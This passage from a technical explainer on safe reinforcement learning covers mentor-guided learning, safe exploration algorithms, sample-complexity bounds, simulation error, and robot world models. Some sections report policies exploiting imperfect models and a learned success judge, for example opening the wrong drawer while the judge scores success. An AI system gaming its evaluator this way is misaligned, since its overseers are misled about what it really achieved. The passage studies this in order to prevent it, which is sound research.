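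The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and it covers only agents that must do well in *every* computable environment. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent, one that weighs possible environments by their probability, which sensibly stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially gives a probability of one half that it will never pay. Each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Trying the second action at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again. It may miss a better action, but it also stops taking risks.

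### Asking a mentor

A learner that can ask for help can find out which action is safe without trying the others. In a 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the learner can query a *mentor* at any step, and the mentor shows what it would do in that situation. The learner never observes how likely a catastrophe was, because in practice one sees only whether it happened. The aim is for the learner to become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

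To need fewer answers than there are situations, the learner has to carry each answer over to similar cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this assumption *local generalization*:

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action there. Under the inequality, using the mentor's answer for a different situation $s'$ in $s$ lowers this chance by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For instance, an answer about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also good for a 3.1 mm spot.

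Even with this assumption, a mentor isn't always enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, any learner whose share of queries falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. With $L = 1$ and 10,000 sections, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But a learner that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without a question. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions and has a chance of survival of about 1 in 77,000.

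Better results are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. The algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell then makes both the extra risk and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor approach zero. It learns a default policy from the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it follows that policy only if the mentor chose the same action in a similar enough situation in an earlier query. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

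The 2025 paper extends the result to full reinforcement learning, where actions change later situations. The learner is never reset and has no prior knowledge of the environment. Plaut and colleagues compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so a crash counts against the learner for the rest of the run. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor both go to zero as the run gets longer.

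However, a learner can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. In the part of the 2025 analysis that deals with avoiding catastrophe, the bound on the number of queries over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 queries when $n$ is 1 and about 534,000 when $n$ is 10. In the second case, the bound on the learner's extra risk would fall by only about half over those steps. A learner might do better than these bounds in practice, but they offer little reassurance for a robot that sees through a camera.

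Local generalization can also fail. If the risk of cancer jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm, a learner that treats a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm one will confidently reuse the wrong answer. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only some way to detect unfamiliar situations. The difficulty then lies in detecting them. Without any assumption of local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple. In the extreme case, every action except the mentor's is fatal, so a near match doesn't help and the learner can't make a single mistake.

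Under all these results, the learner is only roughly as safe as its mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that can at least earn more reward than its mentor. It explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability of a handover goes to zero. In a small simulated world with irreversible states and a weak mentor, an approximation of Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The ideal version has to weigh every computable environment, which no real computer can do.

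### Starting from a policy that is already safe

A learner can also rely on prior knowledge instead of a mentor. In *ActSafe*, As and colleagues describe a method that starts from policies known to be safe and explores only with policies that stay within the safety limits even under pessimistic estimates. As its model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and neighbouring policies also qualify as safe. The authors prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach this way. It can't reach a better policy if getting there requires trying policies that it can't show to be safe.

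*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which needs only one cautious policy to fall back on.

1. The designers supply the cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on past records. It must stay within a cost budget $d$ under every model of the environment that they consider plausible.
2. The learner fits a model of the environment that also estimates its own uncertainty. In practice this is a group of neural networks, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.
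3. Using this model, the learner estimates what the cautious policy would cost from any situation, and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. With a large enough penalty, the estimate is an upper bound on the true expected cost.
4. Before each real action, the learner adds the cost so far in the episode to the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy:

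$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t)$$

5. If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.
6. After the episode, the learner updates its model and trains a new policy inside it. A simulated run ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain.

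In the formula, $c_\tau$ is the cost at step $\tau$, $Q_c$ is the pessimistic cost, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count a little less. Suppose the budget is 5, the car has used 3, and discounting is negligible. If the pessimistic cost of the proposed action is 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the action goes ahead. If the model is less certain and the pessimistic cost rises to 2.2, the total is 5.2 and the cautious policy takes over. Every action that passes the check leaves enough of the budget for the cautious policy to finish the episode. The switch resembles the safety filters that engineers put on robot hardware, but here the learner also trains to avoid triggering it.

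Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *ActSafe* has no such guarantee on reward during learning, because it first explores without regard to reward and may perform badly until that phase ends.

The cautious policy is the most important prior knowledge behind this guarantee. From every state, including those that only the new policy would visit, its expected cost must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. The designers also need to know a limit on how complex the environment's behaviour is and how sharply it can change, and the model's uncertainty estimates must be wide enough to contain the true behaviour. If the cautious policy is unsafe in some part of the environment, switching to it there could cause the harm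 it was meant to prevent.

### Sampling possible worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, which uses similar knowledge differently. The designers supply an approximate model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under every model within that bound. The learner then draws many random models and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter safety limit in all of them. Each exploration policy must also gather a minimum amount of information. When no safe policy can do so, the learner stops exploring and returns the most rewarding policy known to be safe.

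The proof works because, with enough random models, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth. The number required grows quickly with the number of variables that describe the state. For an error bound of 2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives a minimum of 250 models with two variables and 13,700 with four, and both figures leave out a further term that would raise them. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice.

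### How the methods did in experiments

SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five random seeds, and came close to the best possible reward. A variant that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit on both tasks. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than versions of *ActSafe* that only explored during their first three or five episodes.

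Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had trained under slightly wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. It also stayed within the limit when it controlled a cart-pole from three stacked 64-by-64 greyscale images, and when its cautious policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

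Both methods then learned on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. SOOPER, starting from a policy trained in a simulator, roughly doubled that policy's reward over five seeds and met the safety limit throughout. SBSRL, starting from recordings of real driving, improved on its initial policy over three seeds and also met the limit, while a variant that used only the average cost estimate had more costly collisions. The cost in the SBSRL test was the kinetic energy lost in hitting the tyres, and the car could recover from these collisions. On the car, both methods used groups of neural networks, for which the conditions of the proofs are hard to check. The results are good evidence that the designs work, but so few runs can't rule out a rare disaster.

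*ActSafe* shows how much safety can depend on how learning starts. In simple simulated tasks, using a statistical model close to the one in the theory, it never behaved unsafely during learning, though it ended with a lower reward than less cautious methods. In harder tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first let every method collect 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, to stand in for supervised practice. *ActSafe* then had far fewer violations than the other methods, though it still had some. This warm-up was less than 5 per cent of the data, but if errors were fatal, a 99 per cent chance of surviving it would require a risk of about one in 20 million per step.

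A limit on expected cost doesn't stop the chance of survival from shrinking with each episode either. Suppose that a fatal crash adds one point of cost and the limit is 0.01 points per episode. A policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 counts as safe, but its chance of getting through 100 episodes is only 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving $N$ episodes, the limit would have to be about $0.01/N$. Both race-car methods also learn in episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start each time, which would be impossible after a fatal crash. Vignola and colleagues name these manual resets as a practical difficulty.

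### The price of zero violations

Tightening a limit makes learning slower, and theorists have worked out by how much. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals for a learner that can query a simulator about any action in any state. In the relaxed version, the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$. In the strict version, it may not exceed the limit at all. Leaving out logarithms, the numbers of samples required are

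$$N_{\text{relaxed}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{strict}} \approx \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\varepsilon$ is also the permitted shortfall in reward. The *Slater constant* $\zeta$ measures how far inside the limit the safest policy stays. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no safety limit, so a small tolerance makes safety almost free in samples. For the strict goal, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which means that no cleverer algorithm can avoid the extra cost in the worst case.

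The strict goal needs $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times as many samples. Since $\zeta$, the safest policy's margin, can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, this factor depends only on the margin as a fraction of its maximum. A margin of 10 per cent of the maximum multiplies the samples by 100, and 1 per cent by 10,000.

The factor comes from the learner's safety margin. To be sure of meeting the true limit, the learner aims for a limit that is stricter by $\Delta$. It can always reach the stricter limit by mixing in a little of the safest policy, but this may reduce the reward by up to $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. When $\zeta$ is small, keeping that loss below $\varepsilon$ requires a very small $\Delta$. The learner then has to estimate costs to the same accuracy, and ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the samples.

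A learner that must act in sequence without a simulator faces the same gap. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of length $H$ are enough for the relaxed goal and about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for the strict one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on $1/\zeta^2$ when the goal is a good long-run average reward.

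In all three results, "zero violation" describes only the final policy, and the learner may break the limit during learning. Liu and colleagues also bound violations during learning, but in their total a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one, which makes no sense if the unsafe one was fatal.

Safety in every episode again requires a known safe policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a learner that switches to such a policy when necessary and, with high probability, never exceeds the expected-cost limit. Its regret bound includes one term proportional to $1/\xi$ and another proportional to $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the known policy's safety margin. Finding where the safety limit lies also takes extra samples. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) proves a lower bound on the samples needed to choose the best safe option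 in a bandit problem, and the bound includes a term for locating each option's safety threshold. If increasing an option's intensity raises reward and danger at the same rate, that term triples the bound.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) gives a more encouraging result for a learner that explores first and receives its reward function only afterwards. With high probability, the learner stays safe throughout exploration, and it needs almost no more samples than it would without the safety requirement. The difference is probably small partly because a learner that must prepare for any reward already has to explore very widely.

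For fatal errors, the strict bounds on the number of episodes become prohibitively large. The Slater constant $\zeta$ can't exceed the limit itself, so if the limit is 0.001 catastrophes per episode, $\zeta$ is at most 0.001. With episodes of 100 steps, the strict goal in the analysis by Liu and colleagues then takes at least ten billion times as many episodes as the relaxed one. That analysis allows for costs that recur at every step, so a one-off catastrophe may need far fewer. But even over 10,000 episodes, with a risk of 0.001 in each, a learner would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving.

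## What happens to risk when a model replaces the real world?

A learner can avoid fatal mistakes by practising in a computer model, where crashes do no damage. The model can be one that the learner fits to its own data, or a simulator that engineers build from known physics. But the finished policy has to run in the real world, and it may have learned to rely on things that are true only in the model.

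With a fitted model, practice and real experience usually alternate. The method of Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, is typical:

1. The learner takes random actions in the real environment to collect some initial data.
2. It fits a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action.
3. It practises inside the model. Each practice run, or *rollout*, starts from a state that the robot has really visited. The policy chooses the actions and the model predicts their results.
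4. It updates the policy on a mixture of about 10 per cent real steps and 90 per cent predicted ones.
5. It runs the new policy in the real environment for an episode, adds the results to its data and returns to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 use no real interactions, which makes these methods sample-efficient. Harm can occur only during steps 1 and 5 and after the finished policy is deployed.

### The simulation lemma

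*Model error* is the gap between what the model predicts and what the real environment does. Small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the predicted total reward. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper bound on that total error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out the standard proof and then derives a tighter bound.

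Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.99, any policy can earn at most $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. The model's only error is in its probabilities for the next state, which are slightly off. We measure this error with the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities. If the model makes one outcome 0.005 too likely and another 0.005 too unlikely, the distance is 0.01, and half a per cent of the probability is on the wrong outcome.

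Let $E$ be the largest error, over all states, in the model's prediction of a policy's total reward. We can bound it as follows:

- The value of a state is the reward now plus 0.99 times the expected value of the next state. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so any error comes from the next state.
- The model puts 0.005 of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong state can be worth at most 100 points more or less than the right one, so this contributes at most $0.99 \times 0.005 \times 100 = 0.495$.
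- The model may also misjudge the value of the next state itself, by at most $E$. After discounting, this contributes at most $0.99E$.
- Together, $E \le 0.495 + 0.99E$, so $0.01E \le 0.495$ and $E \le 49.5$.

In general, with a discount factor $\gamma$, a transition error $\epsilon_T$ in L1 distance and a reward error $\epsilon_R$, the bound is

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

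where $V$ is the policy's real value and $\hat V$ its value in the model.

Under this bound, an error of half a per cent per step could therefore put the prediction off by almost half of the full scale in the worst case. Lobel and Parr point out that this figure is too high, because the proof counts newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100 per cent. Their corrected bound is about 33.1 points for the same numbers, and they prove that no smaller bound can hold in general.

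The proof uses a simple example, which we can adapt to a robot. In the model, the robot works forever and earns one point per step, for a discounted total of 100. In reality, it breaks with probability 0.005 at each step and earns nothing afterwards, which lowers the expected discounted total to 66.9. If a broken robot incurs a cost of one per step, the model predicts no cost, while the real expected discounted cost is 33.1. The real robot has an even chance of breaking by step 139.

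Most models do far better than this bound, because their errors don't all point in the same direction. But the bound holds only if the error stays below $\epsilon_T$ for every state and action, and a learner with little data can't check this for states and actions it has never tried. When the learner uses the model to choose a policy, the model may also overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one, so the chosen policy can fall short of the best by up to twice the bound.

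### Why short rollouts help

Lobel and Parr's analysis shows that if a model has an error of half a per cent per step, at least 95 per cent of its predicted probability still matches the true distribution after 10 steps. After 500 steps, the guaranteed match is only 8 per cent.

A fitted model's predictions can also get worse over a rollout, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. A slightly wrong prediction may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next one even less accurate, a problem called *compounding error*. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model that predicts video of a simulated robot arm. On a standard scale of visual difference, the error was 0.047 for rollouts of 128 frames and 0.091 for rollouts of 512.

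MBPO, an influential algorithm from 2019, limits compounding error by keeping rollouts short and starting them from stored real states. The learner can then practise the end of a task without simulating all the earlier steps.

Rollouts that are too short are also dangerous. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian yet but is going too fast to stop in time. If the car needs three seconds to stop and the rollout covers only one, the model doesn't predict the collision until it is unavoidable. A safe rollout has to be longer than the stopping time but short enough for the predictions to stay accurate, and for some systems no such length may exist.

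### Model exploitation

Training favours actions with a high predicted reward, and some actions have one only because the model is wrong about them, so training doesn't encounter the model's errors at random. Suppose the model for the USB task was built from data on gentle insertions only. It might predict that pushing twice as hard gets the connector in twice as fast, since nothing in its data ever bent. Practice in this model would teach the arm to push hard, and more practice would reinforce that behaviour.

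This is *model exploitation*. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers had long described policies as exploiting a model's uncertain regions, and the phrase became standard after Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) and the MBPO paper. The 2026 paper gives it an exact definition. A model $\hat{\mathcal T}$ of the true environment $\mathcal T$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

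$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. In other words, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable. If a learner can adjust its action probabilities continuously, as most can, then almost every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies wrongly. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly despite their errors and cases where every policy scores the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent the problem.

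The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the model wrongly ranks the new policy above the old one. If no such change exists for any policy, the model must rank every pair of policies correctly.

By itself, this says little about harm, because the misranked policies may differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore also asks when a model can reverse a ranking by more than $\varepsilon$ points in both worlds. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can't do so as long as the learner plans no further ahead than a *safe horizon* of

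$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. The planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. With $\delta = 0.005$, as before, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of one point, the safe horizon is about 15 steps. At 100 steps, the theorem rules out only reversals of more than 33.1 points, the same figure as in the corrected simulation lemma. For small errors, the safe horizon is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so planning twice as far ahead with the same tolerance requires cutting $\delta$ to about a quarter.

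These results cover environments with finitely many states and actions. They show that a harmful policy could look good in the model, but they don't show how often training produces such a policy.

### Video models that predict too much success

Many recent robot systems practise in a *world model* that generates video. The world model takes a camera image and a series of actions and predicts the frames that would follow. A separate program then checks whether the predicted frames show success. The policy is often a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

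The training data for world models contain mostly successful attempts, so the models tend to predict success. In one test case in *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction describes a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a video of a successful lift. The objects look right in all 16 frames, so a check of image quality alone would miss the error. Jiang and colleagues show a grasp that succeeds in the predicted video but fails on the real robot. A policy that learns from such a video earns reward for a movement that doesn't work.

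In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a real Franka arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They altered the actions of successful demonstrations, for example by releasing the cup early, and ran the altered versions on the arm to see which failed. A world model trained further on successful demonstrations alone predicted a result closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. When the training also included the altered attempts and their true outcomes, the number fell to 10, and to 12 in a repeat.

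A model can also reduce false successes by predicting failure for everything. On one set of long simulated tasks, the repaired model gave low scores to 97 per cent of failures, but also to 99 per cent of successes. Xu and colleagues therefore check whether a model can distinguish successes from failures. On the simulated tasks most like its new training data, the repaired model distinguished them much better than it had before the repair, though it wrongly rejected 38 per cent of successes, up from 31 per cent. The researchers didn't test policies trained on these predictions, so the results don't show how much harm the false successes would cause.

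The repair also requires real interactions, because somebody has to make the arm fail on purpose. Dropping a cup does little harm, but nobody would crash cars to collect data, so the failures that matter most are the least likely to be in a learned model's training data.

Overoptimism is also a problem when people use a world model to test a policy before releasing it. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared success rates in generated video with results from a conventional simulator, across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline model's estimates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and training on altered actions cut this to 7.1. The baseline most clearly overrated weak policies, which a pre-release test needs to catch, because it turned failed grasps into completed ones.

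A model that is accurate in familiar scenes can fail when something changes. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a basket made a policy's success rate collapse in the reference environment, but a world model still predicted high success. *GreenWAM* (2026) reported a similar difference in simulation for a system that predicts video and actions together. In familiar scenes, the system's policy succeeded in 86 to 96 per cent of episodes, except among the 6 per cent with the largest prediction errors. In altered scenes, success depended far more on prediction accuracy.

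Despite these errors, practice with world models does improve robots' performance on real hardware. The evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) and *WorldArena 2.0* (2026).

| Source | Robot tasks | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Three tasks on a Franka arm | 51% | 80% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three tasks on an AgileX arm | 16% | 29% |
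| Chen and colleagues | Two tasks on a G1 robot | 68% | 80% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Four tasks | 43% | 75% |
| *WorldArena 2.0* | Lifting a bottle (task progress) | 10% | 25–30% |

All of these figures come from real robots. They show that practicing in the model was useful, but not how many of the successes in the model failed to carry over to the real robots. The robots also still failed often, especially the AgileX arm.

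Chen and colleagues reduce the influence of false successes by training a second network to estimate how unreliable each predicted clip is. They multiply the reward by $1 - \alpha H$, where $H$ is the estimated unreliability and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.8$, a predicted success keeps 76 per cent of its reward. The best $\alpha$ varied between sets of tasks. The improvement on the real robot was five more successes in 40 trials.

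Policies can also exploit the program that judges their success. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robot policies trained against a learned visual judge, without a world model. Training to open a drawer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. The judge's accuracy and the success rate both looked good, so neither would have revealed the problem.

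### Penalising danger inside the model

A model can also make learning safer by predicting an accident before it happens. Thomas and colleagues used this idea to build SMBPO, a safe version of MBPO. The engineer specifies which states are unsafe, such as a robot lying on the ground. The algorithm must avoid these states and any *irrecoverable* ones, from which the robot will end up in an unsafe state whatever it does.

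In SMBPO's training, reaching an unsafe state ends the task and brings a penalty $C$ at every later step, forever. The penalty has to outweigh any reward that the robot could collect on its way to the accident. If an accident always follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state, it is enough that

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and $H^* = 10$, the penalty must exceed 0.106 per step, or about 10.6 points in total. If an accident can take 100 steps to follow, the total rises to about 173 points, because discounting makes a distant penalty count for less.

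The guarantee requires a *calibrated* model, which gives a set of possible next states for each action that always includes the true next state. The planner assumes the worst state in the set. If some action still looks at least as good as staying safe forever on the lowest reward, then the action the planner chooses is safe. In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be so large that no action passes this test, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

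The working version of SMBPO departs from the theory. It averages over the predictions of a group of neural networks, because assuming the worst prediction made the learner too cautious to explore. It therefore has no proof of safety and has to be judged by experiments.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without the head touching the ground. Plain MBPO learned efficiently but committed more safety violations because its objective didn't penalize them. SMBPO roughly matched or outperformed several safe methods that don't use a model, with far fewer violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning.

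MBPO and SMBPO use the same kind of model and the same short rollouts. The model makes both efficient, but SMBPO is safer because of the penalty. Even SMBPO collects its first data with random actions, so the model can't prevent accidents at that stage.

### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to video world models and vision-language-action policies. The robot has to complete a task without touching an obstacle. Training works as follows:

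1. From one starting image and instruction, the policy proposes 16 different attempts, in blocks of eight actions.
2. The world model predicts the video for each attempt.
3. One network scores the predicted frames for success. Another estimates the probability of contact at each step, from the world model's internal description of the current scene and the actions that the policy proposes.
4. The average over the 16 riskiest steps becomes the attempt's cost. Averaging over the whole attempt would dilute a brief collision.
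5. The policy learns to prefer attempts with high success scores and low costs. If the average cost exceeds a budget of 0.2, the weight on cost rises.

The researchers trained the world model and the contact predictor on 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, then added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to adapt the system to real robots. No real robot had to hit anything to provide training data, whereas Xu and colleagues needed deliberate failures on their robot arm.

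The researchers then ran the SafeDojo policy on Franka arms in five tasks, with a box in the way and ten trials per task. It completed 38 of the 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the box. The policy trained with Jiang and colleagues' method, which has no safety cost, completed 33 trials, but only 11 without touching the box. Both policies had been trained in video models, so that training alone didn't make a policy safe.

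Ten trials per task is a small sample, and the simulated results are less impressive. On the type of obstacle layout it had trained on, SafeDojo completed the task without a collision 53 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the next best method. On new layouts, the two were almost level at 49.6 and 49.5 per cent. Across the 16 tasks with familiar layouts, SafeDojo still hit an obstacle in about 27 per cent of episodes, compared with 36 per cent for the starting policy. AEGIS, a filter that corrects risky actions as the robot moves, collided in only about 18 per cent, but it completed half as many tasks as SafeDojo.

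Meeting a safety limit in the model doesn't guarantee that the robot meets it. On one simulated task, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the robot arm hit the obstacle in 28 per cent of test episodes. The predicted cost is an average of contact probabilities over a few steps, not a collision rate, and the researchers say it doesn't establish safety in deployment. It also treats a light brush and a hard blow alike.

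### Simulators that engineers build

Engineers can put rare accidents into a hand-built simulator. But the simulator can be wrong about friction, delays or people's behaviour, and a policy can exploit those mistakes. The loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to the real world is called the *sim-to-real gap*. In the peg-insertion work by Bronars and colleagues, for example, success was nearly certain in simulation but not on the real arm.

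The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means training across many versions of the simulator with different physical settings. A policy that works on a hundred slightly different floors will probably work on the next one. Han and Feng (2026) show in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that a policy trained this way can still be unsafe. They trained policies for two tasks and ran them in 64 new simulated environments that stood in for the real world. In the navigation task, the cost limit was 10.

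| Method | Cost in training | Cost in new environments | Reward in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard simulator | 9.7 | 29.6 | 91 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 83 |
| SPiDR (pessimistic cost estimates) | 10.0 | 11.2 | 43 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 50 |

Every method met the cost limit in training, so the training costs did not show that any would exceed it in new environments. Domain randomisation had more than three times the permitted cost in the new environments and did worse than training in a single simulator. In a driving task with a limit of 20, its cost was lower than the single simulator's (21.6 compared with 31.0) but still over the limit.

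A policy that can't tell which environment it is in has to use one behaviour for all of them. If a dry road calls for one action and an icy road for another, no single choice is right on both. Han and Feng therefore give the policy a short numerical description of its environment, which it estimates from recent experience. Their guarantee concerns the error in this estimate. After $N$ real interactions, the expected cost of the ordinary policy satisfies

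$$J_c \le d + L_c\,\epsilon(N)$$

where $d$ is the limit, $\epsilon(N)$ the expected error of the estimate and $L_c$ how sharply the cost changes with that error. If $L_c = 5$ and $\epsilon(N) = 0.4$, the policy may exceed the limit by 2. The system therefore starts with a more cautious version of the policy, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes. It meets the limit if this caution lowers the expected cost by at least $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$, or 2 in the example. As experience accumulates, the estimate improves and the policy can become less cautious.

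The guarantee holds only if the real environment falls within the range of the simulated ones and stays the same during use, so a road that freezes overnight isn't covered. The policy must also already be safe in simulation when it has the right description. The theorem guarantees a sufficiently cautious setting only after some minimum number of real interactions, so it doesn't cover the first ones. Han and Feng choose the amount of caution from tests in simulation, so an error in the simulator could make the safety margin too small.

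### Does the risk just move?

A model can reduce total risk rather than just move it from training to use, but only if it prevents more harm in training than its errors add in use. Learner A from the earlier worked example caused 10 harmful events during 100,000 real training steps and another 10 in a million steps of use. Suppose a model lets it train with only 5,000 real steps at the same harm rate. Training then causes 0.5 events, 9.5 fewer than before. The total falls from 20 to 14.5 if model errors add 4 events in use, but rises to 25.5 if they add 15.

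Training happens once, but every copy of the policy has the same flaws, so the balance of risk changes as more robots use it. If 100 robots each run this policy for a million steps, 4 extra events per robot add up to 400, while the number avoided in training is still 9.5. A flaw that is acceptable in one laboratory robot may therefore be unacceptable in a product, unless somebody finds and fixes it early.

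Risk shrinks when the predictions that matter for safety are short. In a test on one of SafeDojo's simulated tasks, judging attempts from the current scene and the proposed actions gave 48 per cent collision-free success, compared with 36 per cent when judging them from predicted future states alone. Jiang and colleagues shorten the predictions by starting some rollouts near the points where the current policy fails, such as just before a grasp. This doesn't work for hazards that build up slowly, because their consequences lie further ahead than the model can reliably predict.

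Risk shrinks when the learner realistically estimates where its model is unreliable and avoids relying on it there. SBSRL does this by checking each policy in several sampled models. However, networks trained on the same data can all miss the same hazard, in which case their agreement is little evidence that a policy is safe. If the learner has only a fixed dataset, such as past medical records, it can't discover such an error by testing its policy.

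Real data can correct the model as the policy changes. As a policy improves in the model, it starts to do things that the original data never covered, so the predictions become less reliable just as the learner comes to depend on them. Jiang and colleagues address this by running the partly trained policy in the target environment and refitting the world model to the results. In a test where a conventional simulator stood in for the real environment, they used 1,500 attempts to fit the first model and 1,000 more to update it. Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for learning directly from 2,500 attempts and 50.9 per cent for an older world-model method without the update.

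Testing a policy before release also requires real interactions, and it takes many to show that accidents are rare. If a robot completes ten trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a collision. Testing may then expose people and equipment to more real interactions than training did.

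## Can a treatment policy be learned safely from past records alone?

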